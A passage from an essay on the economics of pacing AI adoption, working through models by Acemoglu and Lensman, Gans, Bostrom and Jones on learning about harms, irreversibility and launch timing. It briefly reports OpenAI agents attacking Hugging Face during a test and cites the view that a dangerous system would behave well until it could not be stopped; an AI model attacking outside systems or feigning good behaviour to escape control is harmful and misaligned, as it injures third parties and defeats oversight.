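The second effect outweighs the first only if people's prudence is more than twice their risk aversion. If *v* is utility from consumption, absolute risk aversion is −*v*″/*v*′ and measures how much people dislike a gamble. Prudence is −*v*‴/*v*″ and measures how much more they save when future income becomes less certain. In the most common formula for utility, risk aversion at consumption *c* is γ/*c* and prudence is (γ + 1)/*c*, so the condition becomes γ + 1 > 2γ, or γ < 1.

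People with γ = 1 don't mind whether they keep what they have or toss a coin that will either double it or halve it. So in this model, the prospect of learning leads to more prevention only among people who would gladly accept that toss, and many people wouldn't. Gollier and colleagues call their conditions restrictive but plausible.

This is consistent with the example of the valley, because people who have used too much of a substance can usually make up for it by using less later, whereas a government that has flooded a valley cannot. Expecting to learn more is a reason to hold back if going ahead now would take away a choice we may want later. It may be a reason to go ahead if we can correct for early excess.

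### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described why this kind of correction is difficult. While a technology is new, people could change it easily, but they don't yet know what is wrong with it. Firms, workers and customers have organised themselves around it by the time people find out, so changing it is slow and expensive.

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) contrasts technologies that governments managed to replace with others that they didn't. The chemist Thomas Midgley invented both leaded petrol and freon, a refrigerant whose release damaged the ozone layer. In both cases governments decided that the harm outweighed the benefit and moved industry to alternatives that cost more at the time. Petrol cars were harder to replace. They beat electric cars at the start of the twentieth century, and although people have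 known for decades that petrol cars pollute more, large numbers of drivers have only recently begun to switch.

The nuclear power industry also settled on one design early. Heavy-water reactors at first cost less to run than light-water reactors and were probably safer. But the developers of nuclear submarines chose light water, private companies built on that work, and the other designs fell behind.

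So the dilemma tends to hold, but not always. One likely reason for the difference is that drivers could keep using the same filling stations when governments removed lead from petrol, but not when they switched to electric cars. Before anyone knows what harms a new technology causes, we can ask how much people would have to rebuild to change it.

Stopping a technology doesn't always undo its harm. Governments ended the use of leaded petrol but couldn't remove the lead that people had already absorbed. Whether people can stop using a technology also depends on how it is released. A company can switch off an AI model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggest that schools may also be unable to give up chatbots, even if it becomes clear that chatbots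 make students learn less.

### If study alone reveals the harm

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how fast an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be disastrous. It assumes lab learning, meaning that people learn about the harms through time and study, without adopting the technology widely.

Each sector of the economy can use an old technology of quality *Q*ₒ or a new one of quality *Q*ₙ. These grow at rates *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ, and the new one grows faster. There is a chance μ that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it arrives at a rate of λ per year. After a disaster, every sector still using the new technology suffers damage of δ*Q*ₙ a year, and with probability η a sector that was using it can't switch back. As long as nothing happens, belief in the disaster changes at the rate

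dμ/d*t* = −λμ(1 − μ).

The minus sign means that people grow less worried with each year that passes without bad news. They learn fastest when they are most unsure, at μ = 50%, and not at all when they are certain either way.

A sector should adopt the new technology if

α*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > μλη [ *Q*ₒ/(ρ − *g*ₒ) + (δ − α)*Q*ₙ/(ρ − *g*ₙ) ],

where α is how well the new technology suits the sector and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future. The left side is the extra output the sector gets this year. On the right, μλη is the chance per year that a disaster strikes and leaves the sector unable to switch back. The bracket is the cost of being stuck for ever. It consists of the old output the sector can no longer produce and the damage from the new technology, less what the new technology still produces.

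Adoption starts slowly, with the least dangerous sectors, because at first the new technology is hardly better than the old one and the fear of disaster is at its highest. It speeds up later because the damage people should be willing to risk is roughly proportional to 1/μ, where μ is the probability they assign to a disaster. If a sector with a damage of 1 can adopt the technology when μ is 20%, a sector with a damage of 2 can do so at 10% and one with a damage of 4 at 5%. After many years without a disaster, μ falls by a nearly constant percentage each year, so more new sectors qualify each year than the year before.

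As an illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% initial chance that the new technology will lead to disaster. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, does damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and finds each sector with a 50% chance of being stuck with the new technology. The old technology grows by 2% a year, and people discount the future at 4%. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

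There are two reasons to adopt a faster-growing technology more slowly. First, the damage grows along with the technology's abilities. If a yearly loss starts at 1 and grows at rate *g*ₙ forever, its present value is 1/(ρ − *g*ₙ), where ρ is the discount rate. That is about 71 if the technology grows by 2.6% a year and 500 if it grows by 3.8%, so being unable to undo the harm is seven times as bad. Second, most of the benefit from fast growth comes in the distant future, so a short delay loses only a small part of it.

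The rule doesn't hold at first. With these numbers, the condition implies that the first sectors should adopt the faster technology after about nine years and the slower one after about eighteen. The faster technology stays ahead for a little over twenty years because its advantage over the old one builds up sooner, and then it falls behind. The rule also applies only in sectors where the damage is larger than the benefit. Where the damage is smaller, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth calls for faster adoption.

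Firms left to themselves would adopt a new technology too early, since they bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt it for the wrong uses first, because a use that badly harms other people may do the firm little damage. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. Their model treats lost output as the only harm from delay, so it leaves out anyone who dies waiting for a cure.

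The equation for μ does not depend on how many sectors are using the technology, so in this model people learn as much about the danger when nobody has adopted it as when everybody has. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification, saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses without wide adoption. They suggest that future work consider what happens if early adoption helps people learn.

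### If only adoption reveals the harm

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, works out that case in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025). His main assumption is learning by adopting, which means that people discover a technology's harms only by putting it to real use. He gets nearly the opposite result, mostly because of this one change.

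His model has two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit *b* in each period and, if the technology is harmful, a damage *d* that is larger than *b*. The technology is harmful with probability μ, and a payoff in the second period counts for β times as much as one in the first. If a share *x* of the economy adopts a harmful technology in the first period, the chance that the harm is discovered is *x*, so full adoption reveals for certain whether the technology is harmful, and nothing is learned without some adoption.

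If the benefit is 1, the damage is 4, β is 0.9 and the chance of harm is 35%, adopting for one period is worth 1 − 0.35 × 4 = −0.4 on average. Anyone who looks only at that period will therefore refuse. The break-even chance of harm for a single period is 1/4.

Now suppose that people can drop the technology after the first period if it proves harmful. There is a 65% chance that it is harmless, in which case they keep it and gain another 1. Full adoption is worth

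1 − 1.4 + 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.185,

so they should go ahead. They accept an expected loss of 0.4 now to find out whether they can have the benefit later. In general, full adoption is better than none if

μ < (1 + β)*b*/(*d* + β*b*),

which is about 39% with these numbers. Gans's 2024 manuscript has a minus sign instead of the plus under the line, which would raise the limit to 61%. The plus is correct, as a chance of 50% shows. Full adoption is then worth 1 − 2 + 0.45 = −0.55, although 50% is well under 61%.

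Limited adoption is a mistake in this case. If half the economy adopts, the plan is worth about −0.09, because half the economy bears the risk and the harm may still go unnoticed. At least two-thirds must adopt before the information gained justifies the risk. But this assumes that the chance of discovering the harm equals the share of the economy that adopts. A fault that affects one patient in a hundred would probably show up in a few hospitals, so we can learn much more from a small trial release than the model implies.

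The answer changes if people can't drop the technology. Full adoption gives them the same information as before, but they can't act on it. They face the same bad bet in both periods, so full adoption is worth −0.4 − 0.9 × 0.4 = −0.76. Partial adoption is worth about −0.08 if a tenth of the economy adopts and about −0.32 if half does. The best choice is to adopt nothing, which is worth 0.

In the third case, people can drop the technology, and study alone has an 80% chance of revealing the harm if there is one. Suppose they wait for the result and adopt if the study finds nothing. There is a 65% chance that the technology is harmless, which gains them 1, and a 0.35 × 0.2 = 7% chance that it is harmful and the study missed it, which loses them 3. Waiting is worth

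0.9 × (0.65 × 1 − 0.07 × 3) ≈ 0.40.

If they adopt at once while the study goes on, they also take the first period's expected loss of 0.4, which brings the total to about zero, so they should wait.

| How people learn of the harm | Can they drop the technology? | Adopt fully at once | Adopt nothing at first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By adopting | Yes | 0.185 | 0 | Adopt |
| By adopting | No | −0.76 | 0 | Hold back |
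| By study | Yes | about 0 | 0.40 | Wait |
| By study | No | −0.76 | 0.40 | Wait |

The benefit, the damage and the chance of harm are the same in every row. Two people could therefore agree on all three and still disagree about what to do, because one expects study to reveal the harm and the other doesn't.

The result also depends on how worried people were at the start. With a 20% chance of harm, which is below the break-even point, people who can drop the technology should adopt it fully in the first period, however they learn. If they can't drop it and can only learn by adopting, the prospect of learning makes them slightly more careful. About 69% of the economy should then adopt at first, because that plan is worth 0.43, compared with 0.38 for full adoption.

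Gans also finds that a pessimist who can't undo adoption may have a reason to adopt some of the technology to learn about it. With these payoffs, that holds only if the chance of harm is between 25% and about 29%. Above that, the pessimist should adopt none of it.

Preparing for the harm can matter as much as learning about it. If better defences reduce the damage from 4 to 3, people who face a 35% chance of harm and can't drop the technology once they adopt it should no longer hold back completely. Their best plan is instead for about 46% of the economy to adopt at first, a plan worth about 0.09.

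### Which harms people can study beforehand

*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, the journal Economic Policy's summary of Gans's work for general readers, says that the value of a pause depends on what people learn during it, and that if they can't learn anything, they have no option but to push forward unless they are "really worried". With the payoffs above, "really worried" means a chance of harm above 39% if people can drop the technology and above 29% if they can't. These figures fall quickly as the damage grows. If the damage is 100 instead of 4, a 2% chance is too high, even if people can drop the technology afterwards.

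Gans thinks, with good reason, that the harms of AI mostly won't show up in a laboratory. People test drugs, building materials and many other products before sale because these behave much the same in the test as afterwards. AI's effects often depend on how people respond to it, and they respond differently once everyone is using it. A researcher can measure whether students given a chatbot for a month write better essays, but it is much harder to learn from such a test whether students will work less once they all have one and teachers have changed their exams, or whether new kinds of personal tuition will make up for it.

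But this argument is strongest for effects on jobs, schools and politics, which forecasters have also been worst at predicting. It is weaker for harms that come from what a system can do, such as giving useful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Developers can test for that before release, and no government would want to find out from an attack. The Economic Policy summary itself limits the case for delay through lab learning to "non-existential risks", meaning those that don't threaten human survival. Learning by adopting is no use against a disaster that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from it.

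If people could learn about the harm either by using the technology or by studying it first, they would have to decide whether the study was worth waiting for. In the example, adopting a technology that people can drop is worth 0.185. Waiting is worth more than that if the study has at least a 58% chance of catching the harm. A pause before releasing a model that might help with weapons could well meet that threshold, but a pause to find out how chatbots affect friendship probably wouldn't.

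Both models also assume that studying a technology is harmless, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The test revealed a danger before wide adoption, as Acemoglu and Lensman would hope, but some of the harm fell on people outside OpenAI. The more capable a system is, the more its developers need to protect others while testing it.

Some economists propose options between full adoption and pure study. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) would have the regulator either release an algorithm at once or test it first and then release or withdraw it. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) calls for more small experiments that can identify harms while people can still limit them, rather than for everyone to adopt AI as fast as possible.

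### What harmless years prove

People often argue that a technology must be safe because nothing terrible has happened yet. How good this argument is depends on how likely a quiet period would have been if the technology were dangerous. Let μ be the chance of danger before the quiet period, and let *q* be the chance that the period would be quiet even if the danger were real. By Bayes' rule, the chance of danger afterwards is

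μ*q*/(μ*q* + 1 − μ).

Both models use this rule with different values of *q*. In Gans's model, *q* is the share of the economy that hasn't adopted the technology. In Acemoglu and Lensman's, it is e^(−λ*t*), the chance that a disaster that will eventually happen hasn't happened after *t* years.

Suppose there is a 35% chance that a technology will eventually cause a disaster, and that the disaster, if it is coming, arrives at a rate of 10% a year. After ten quiet years *q* is about 0.37, and the chance of an eventual disaster has fallen to

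0.35 × 0.37/(0.35 × 0.37 + 0.65) ≈ 17%.

That is a large change, and ignoring it would be a mistake. After twenty quiet years, the chance would be about 7%.

The calculation assumes that the disaster was equally likely to arrive in each of the ten years. That may be reasonable for a technology that stays the same, such as a chemical that factories have always used in the same way, but not for one that becomes dangerous only when it reaches a certain level of ability. If no system has reached that level, the ten years would have passed without disaster whether or not the danger was real, so *q* is 1 and the chance of disaster is still 35%.

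Years without visible harm are also weak evidence of safety if the harm takes a long time to appear. Gollier and colleagues point out that the risk of disease from asbestos seems to depend on how long a person is exposed to it. Ten years without illness would have been little evidence that people could safely work with it for thirty.

Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* illustrates this kind of threshold with a patient who wants to take an experimental drug. His doctor warns him that 100 mg may not be safe, but he takes it and is fine. The same happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. He decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor never made a false prediction, because she only said that nobody knew where the dangerous dose began.

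Alexander thinks people make the patient's mistake about AI. Some worried about models trained with a certain amount of computing power, then about models trained with ten times as much, and both turned out to be safe. When they then worried about models trained with a hundred times as much, their opponents called them oversensitive. Alexander replies that AI would surely become able to do serious damage at some point, so it makes sense to check at each step, even though the first few models checked will probably be safe.

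How much trust the doctor should lose depends on how confident she was. Alexander illustrates this with the war in Ukraine. On one theory, each new kind of Western weapon carries a 2% chance that Russia will use a nuclear weapon, and on the other, the chance is zero. Someone who starts out thinking the theories equally likely should still give the first a 48.5% chance after three deliveries without a nuclear attack. If the first theory had put the chance at 90%, the same three deliveries would have reduced the theory's probability to about 0.1%. So the absence of a catastrophe so far counts heavily against people who said that the next model would be one, but very little against people who said that it had a small chance of being one.

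To make the drug example more exact, suppose there is a 35% chance that AI has a dangerous threshold somewhere in its next ten levels of ability, that each level is equally likely to be that threshold, and that any system that reaches it does harm immediately.

| Levels passed without harm | Chance that the threshold is still ahead | Chance that the next level is the dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
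| 0 | 35% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 27% | 3.9% |
| 6 | 18% | 4.4% |
| 9 | 5.1% | 5.1% |

Each level that proves safe gives people less reason to believe the threshold exists, but slightly more reason to fear the next step. Someone deciding whether to build the next system needs the figures in the last column. It can be true both that the warnings have become less credible, as a critic might say, and that the next model is as risky as ever, as a developer might say.

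The argument can also excuse anybody who keeps predicting a disaster that never comes. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten asked when the doctor should conclude that the drug is harmless. Another replied that if we are 99% sure something will happen within 1,000 days, and each day is equally likely, our confidence should barely change after one day without it but fall to about 50% after 990. This calculation is possible only because the prediction has an end date. Someone who says that AI will be dangerous at some level, without saying which, can't lose credibility this way and shouldn't gain it.

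Alexander accepts part of this. His example is a woman who says before every election that the Republicans will make themselves dictators if they win. That risk does not grow with each election, unlike the risk of poisoning as a dose rises, so her warnings deserve less trust after each peaceful term. We therefore need a reason to believe that the chance of harm rises with each step before we can use his argument.

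We have reason to expect some harms from AI to grow as systems become more capable. A system that is better at finding flaws in software can do more damage to computers, and the July attack suggests that people who had warned about this kind of harm were right to keep warning after several years without it. We have less reason to be sure that increasing capability would eventually lead to extinction, because that also depends on whether very capable systems would turn against people.

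Another reader of Alexander's post suggested that the threshold could move, because defenders who practise against each generation of AI may be ready for a level that would have been disastrous without warning. Quiet years would then be worth more than the table shows, since people would be using them to prepare. But defenders get this practice only from failures large enough to notice and small enough to survive. If a dangerous system would behave well until it could no longer be stopped, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, earlier generations would give defenders very little to practise on.

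## Counting the cost of waiting

Tyler Cowen answered the question about boarding a plane of unknown safety by arguing on Marginal Revolution that there is no "ongoing stasis" to choose. Even apart from AI, he wrote, events in Ukraine and Taiwan might end the physical safety Americans were used to. He argued that people would have to live through upheaval anyway, so they should try to get something in return.

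This answer could mean that the world will become more dangerous whatever we do about AI. That may well be true, but it shows only that life without advanced AI has its own risks, not that AI would reduce them. The answer could also mean that AI will arrive on much the same schedule whatever anyone decides. That would nearly settle the question, but it is harder to believe. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their own work in 2026, so the pace depends at least partly on people's choices.

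Cowen is still right that we shouldn't compare AI with a present that stays as it is. Waiting has at least three costs:

- People get the benefits later, and some die before they arrive.
- Other dangers that AI might have reduced remain.
- Rivals who don't wait may get there first.

### The evidence for each cost

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, or about 62 million a year. Nobody disputes the rough size of that figure, but we don't know how many of these people a superintelligence could save. Dario Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, while Cowen expects bottlenecks like those that still leave much of Africa without clean water.

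A delay causes about as many extra deaths when clinical trials are slow as when they are fast. If new cures take ten years to reach everybody, starting a year later pushes every stage back a year, and the extra deaths come to about the number that the cures would eventually prevent each year. A delay causes far fewer extra deaths if AI can't find the cures, or if doctors could find them with more limited systems.

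The evidence about other dangers is mostly theoretical. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster technological development usually lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, even if it raises the risk in the short run. One reason is that people spend less time at each level of technology. Suppose we have to pass through a stage with a 1% chance of catastrophe each year. The total risk is about 33% if the stage lasts forty years and 18% if it lasts twenty. The other reason is that richer societies are willing to give up more for safety.

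Their result is about speeding up every kind of technology together, and they allow for exceptions, such as extreme failures of policy. A race to build AI before anyone knows how to control it could be one. The argument about time also doesn't apply to a danger that comes from a single step. If switching on the first superintelligence has a 20% chance of killing everyone, doing it sooner doesn't reduce that chance.

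There is plenty of evidence that rivals exist, but less about what their existence implies for waiting. Cowen asked why anyone would wait for a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem. He saw no prospect of international cooperation, since governments couldn't even revive the World Trade Organization or stop the war in Ukraine. Bostrom puts the leading developer's lead at a few months. A company that uses two months of a three-month lead for extra tests is still ahead, but one that stops for two years leaves the decision to a rival. How bad that would be depends on whether the rival is less careful, which people tend to assert without much evidence. The risk of falling behind also disappears if both sides stop, but people would still die of cancer during a perfectly enforced worldwide pause.

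### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery than like Russian roulette, the comparison critics often make. A patient with severe heart disease has a small chance of dying on any given day, but the chances add up. An operation might kill him at once or give him many more years in better health. He may do well to accept a large risk, perhaps after waiting a while for a better surgeon.

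Bostrom first considers a choice between launching a superintelligence now and never launching one. The average person alive today has about 40 more years to live, since world life expectancy is about 73 and half of all people are younger than about 30. Bostrom assumes that a superintelligence that works as intended would let doctors keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07% a year, which gives an average of about 1,400 more years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

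(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means when *x* is below about 97%.

If medicine doesn't cure ageing and people gain only 20 years of life, the condition becomes (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the limit falls to one third. The limit rises to two thirds if life after the launch is also twice as good.

The 97% limit therefore comes mostly from the 1,400 years, which nobody has shown that a superintelligence could deliver. But if there is only a 10% chance of the 1,400 years and people otherwise still get their 40, the average after a successful launch is 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years, and the limit is still about 77%. The possible gain is so large that even a sceptic who reasons only from average lifespan has to accept very large risks.

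### When to launch

People can also wait and use the time to make the system safer. Let *p* be the chance that a launch now would kill everyone, and suppose safety research reduces it at a rate *k*. With *k* = 0.1, about a tenth of the remaining risk disappears each year. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one. Someone with a constant death rate *m* lives another 1/*m* years on average, so launching now gives each person an expected (1 − *p*)/*m*₁ years of life.

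Now compare this with waiting a very short time *d*:

- People live through that time, which is worth *d*.
- Safety research lowers the risk by *kpd*, which is worth *kpd*/*m*₁.
- A share *m*₀*d* of people die before the launch, and each of them loses (1 − *p*)/*m*₁.

Waiting is better as long as the two gains are larger than the loss. Dividing by *d* and multiplying by *m*₁ gives

*m*₁ + *kp* > *m*₀(1 − *p*),

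so people should launch once the remaining risk has fallen to

*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *k*).

If the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls at the constant rate *k*, it reaches *p*\* after ln(*p*₀/*p*\*)/*k* years. If *p*₀ is already below *p*\*, it is best to launch at once.

The table uses Bostrom's death rates, *m*₀ = 1/40 and *m*₁ = 1/1,400.

| Starting risk | *k* = 0.01 | *k* = 0.1 | *k* = 0.5 |
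|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | launch now | launch now | wait 1.5 years |
| 20% | launch now | wait 3 months | wait 2.9 years |
| 50% | launch now | wait 9.5 years | wait 4.8 years |
| 80% | wait 14 years | wait 14 years | wait 5.7 years |
| **Risk at which to launch** | 69% | 19% | 4.6% |

Bostrom's Appendix A has the same formula, with *r* in place of *k*. His tables use the percentage by which the risk falls each year, so his figures differ slightly. At a starting risk of 50%, a fall of 10% a year gives 9.4 years, and a fall of 50% a year (*k* = 0.69) gives 3.9. The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong gives 14.3 years for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year. This seems to be a misprint, because the formula gives about 31 and the entry for an 80% risk is also 14.3.

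Very slow and very fast progress both favour a short wait. If research hardly reduces the risk, people gain little by waiting, and if it reduces the risk quickly, they soon get most of the benefit. With a starting risk of 50%, no rate of progress *k* makes the best wait longer than about 9.6 years.

But someone who doesn't know whether *k* is 0.01 or 0.1 can't tell from the formula whether to launch now or in a decade. Nor can someone who is sure that *k* is 0.1 but thinks the starting risk could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. Nobody has measured *k* or the starting risk. Researchers can count how often a model misbehaves in a test, but they have no agreed way to turn that count into a chance of extinction, or to say how fast the chance is falling.

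With a starting risk of 50%, launching too early is a worse mistake than waiting five years unnecessarily. Launching now is worth 700 years per person whatever *k* is. Waiting five years is worth about 653 years if *k* is 0.01, 866 if it is 0.1 and 1,189 if it is 0.5. An unnecessary wait therefore loses about 47 years per person, while launching too early loses about 166 or 489. Someone choosing between these two plans who thinks *k* is either 0.01 or 0.1 should wait if the chance of 0.1 is more than about 22%. So uncertainty about *k* is itself a reason to wait a few years, at least for people who can give rough odds.

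### How other assumptions change the answer

Bostrom also varies what people care about. In his second model, they discount the future by 3% a year, so distant centuries count for little. In his third, life after the launch is also twice as good as now. In his fourth, extra years of life also gradually lose value, so people are less willing to gamble. The table gives his results for a starting risk of 50%, by how much the risk falls each year.

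| What people care about | 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| And life twice as good afterwards | launch now | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| And extra years losing value | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Bostrom concludes that such changes don't overturn the basic result. That is fair when safety research is fast, since all the waits in the last column are between three and four years. When it is slow, the recommended wait goes from none to 29 years and back to none, depending on how much people care about the future and how pleasant they expect it to be.

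The assumed gain in lifespan matters even more. If people would live another 60 years after a successful launch instead of 1,400, the formula gives a wait of about 20 years for *k* = 0.1 and 74 years for *k* = 0.01. Two people who agree about the danger could still differ by decades on how long to wait because one of them doubts that AI can cure ageing.

Progress in ordinary medicine would also make waiting less deadly. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that ageing will slow by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence. It might then make sense to launch in fifty years, because most people alive today could still expect to be alive then, and their risk of dying during the wait would be lower than it is over ten years now. So anyone who favours caution about AI has a good reason to support research on ageing.

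### Fast at first, then a pause

Safety research may not advance at a constant rate. Bostrom expects moderate progress until a system capable of superintelligence exists, because until then researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have the system, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He expects very rapid progress for the first weeks or months after that, then fast progress for about a year, and then diminishing returns.

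If so, the best time to pause is just after the system is built. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then wait some months or a few years before deploying it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei similarly thinks that a delay achieves more now than it would have in 2023.

The plan assumes that people can safely contain the finished system while they study it. OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test in July 2026, so the riskiest time may start before deployment. The plan also assumes that a company or government that has hurried for years will be willing to stop when it is close to its goal.

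Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse to pause again. Work may move to less careful developers, or to the military if the rules exempt it. If computers keep improving during the pause, AI may advance very suddenly afterwards. A temporary ban may also become permanent. He is least worried about a pause in which a leading company uses up its own lead, because it ends automatically when a competitor catches up. His formula leaves out these risks, which depend on how the pause is done, and he doesn't estimate how likely they are.

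### Consent and who gains

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. A heart patient decides for himself whether to have the operation, but a few companies and governments would be deciding for everyone. He thinks developers should have the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, though he doesn't demand unanimous consent, which would amount to a ban.

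A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* similarly complained that the paper leaves the timing of the surgery to a social planner. Bostrom replied that a patient who makes the final decision may still want somebody to work out the trade-offs. He added that people can study the consequences of different choices without settling who should choose, and that the actual process probably won't be very legitimate anyway. This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't answer Häggström's objection, because if consent is necessary, no increase in average lifespan can replace it.

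Häggström also guesses that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but if he is roughly right, Bostrom has misjudged what people want. Bostrom allows for some dislike of gambling, using a figure from studies of how people value ordinary lengths of life. In the choice between now and never, this lowers the highest acceptable risk only from 97% to about 93%. Someone would refuse a 20% risk only if extra years lost value far faster than those studies suggest, or if they cared about something other than their own lifespan. The commenter on LessWrong named some likely concerns, such as wanting one's children to be happy, wanting the world not to end and wanting to live in a world one understands.

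Bostrom answered that people also want their parents to live, which favours an earlier launch, and that AI could help people understand the world. He set aside the wish for the world not to end, leaving it to a separate analysis that he hasn't yet published.

The average also leaves out who gains and who loses. With *k* = 0.1 and a starting risk of 50%, the best time to launch under the formula is now for someone with 8 years left to live and in 13 years for someone with 60 years left. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst off therefore favours launching sooner.

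Bostrom thinks it is a mistake to favour the young, and so a longer wait, on the grounds that a person who has lived to 70 has already had a full life. In his view, this confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80 in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

Bostrom says less about who would receive the treatment. Suppose only one person in a hundred gets the 1,400 years and everyone else keeps their 40. The average life expectancy would still be 0.01 × 1,400 + 0.99 × 40 = 53.6 years, so a launch would raise the average at any risk below about 25%. But 99% of people would face that risk without gaining any years. He sets such questions aside as outside the scope of his paper.

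### Counting people who don't exist yet

The most important limit of the surgery comparison is that everyone alive today will die without treatment, but humanity won't, because new generations replace the old. Bostrom deliberately leaves this out by taking a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. In practice, he considers only people alive today.

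Philosophers disagree about whether the happiness of people who might never exist gives us a reason to create them. *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* gives the main intuition on each side. Future lives could contain the same joy, knowledge and love that make our own lives valuable, so it seems odd to ignore them. Yet if we decline to create a happy person, nobody who exists is worse off.

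Early in the LessWrong discussion, Bostrom said that he wouldn't argue that this view is correct, and that he wanted to work out what follows from it as one possible part of a more complicated morality. One critic objected that the view shouldn't guide society's decisions, because by the same reasoning every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments care much more about present citizens than about possible future ones, since they spend far more on amenities than on nuclear waste or climate change. The critic agreed but said that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

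The critic's answer seems right, though we don't know how much weight most people give to the distant future. Another participant quoted a survey by Schubert and colleagues, who found that people, when asked plainly, don't regard human extinction as uniquely bad. More people saw it as uniquely bad when the researchers asked them to think about how good the future might be.

Bostrom had taken the opposite approach in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). He argued that for someone who wants to maximise total happiness, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth delaying the settlement of space by more than ten million years. Each year's delay loses an immense number of possible happy lives, but galaxies last for billions of years. If a good future lasted only one billion years, a delay of ten million would lose 1% of it, about as much as an extra percentage point of extinction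 risk would.

On this view, the main reason not to wait is that something else may destroy humanity first. Bostrom's 2026 paper cites a simple model of this trade-off. Let *h* be the yearly chance that something other than AI wipes out humanity. Waiting a year raises the chance of surviving the launch from 1 − *p* by about *kp*, a proportional gain of *kp*/(1 − *p*). People should launch when this gain has fallen to *h*, which gives

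*p*\* = *h*/(*h* + *k*).

This is the earlier formula with the chance of extinction in place of the ordinary death rate, and with no background danger after a successful launch. Suppose *h* is 0.1% and the starting risk from AI is again 50%.

| Rate of safety progress | Counting only people alive today | Counting all future people |
|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0.01 | launch now, at 50% risk | wait 170 years, until the risk is 9% |
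| *k* = 0.1 | wait 9.5 years, until the risk is 19% | wait 39 years, until the risk is 1% |
| *k* = 0.5 | wait 4.8 years, until the risk is 4.6% | wait 11 years, until the risk is 0.2% |

If the other dangers are ten times as great, so that *h* is 1%, the wait for *k* = 0.1 falls from 39 years to 17. So someone who counts future people needs to know how dangerous the world would be without superintelligence and whether AI would make it safer. People who count only those alive today can mostly ignore such catastrophes, because ordinary deaths are much more common.

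In 2013 Bostrom wrote that reducing extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. Häggström warned that politicians might take this literally, and he has the same fear about the new paper. It is reasonable to distrust both calculations as guides to policy, because their results depend largely on a prior choice about whose lives to count.

### Greater wealth or longer life

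AI might also make people much richer without making them live much longer. The economist Charles Jones considered this case in "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024). As Bostrom summarises it, a planner decides how long to use an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best length of time depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

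Suppose that each year of using an AI permanently raises consumption by 10% and has a 1% chance of killing everyone. People should continue as long as 10% more consumption is worth more to them than 1% of their lives, which means until they value a year of life at ten times a year's consumption. If they now value it at six times, they should continue for now.

If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's wellbeing, they should use the AI for about forty years. By then they would be 55 times richer, if they are still alive, but would have accepted a 33% chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should stop after about four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and would have accepted a risk of about 4%. The yearly risk and growth rate are the same in both cases, which differ only in how much people benefit from further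 consumption as they get richer.

Jones finds that people should tolerate much more risk if AI also reduces deaths. Cures give people more years of life, and extra years lose value more slowly than extra consumption does. This is why Bostrom's limits are so high. People who expect AI mainly to bring cheaper goods and better software have much less reason to accept a risk of extinction than people who expect it to cure their diseases.

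## Choosing a decision rule when probabilities cannot be defended

Most of the calculations about waiting start from a probability that AI will kill everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't use such probabilities at all. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works here:

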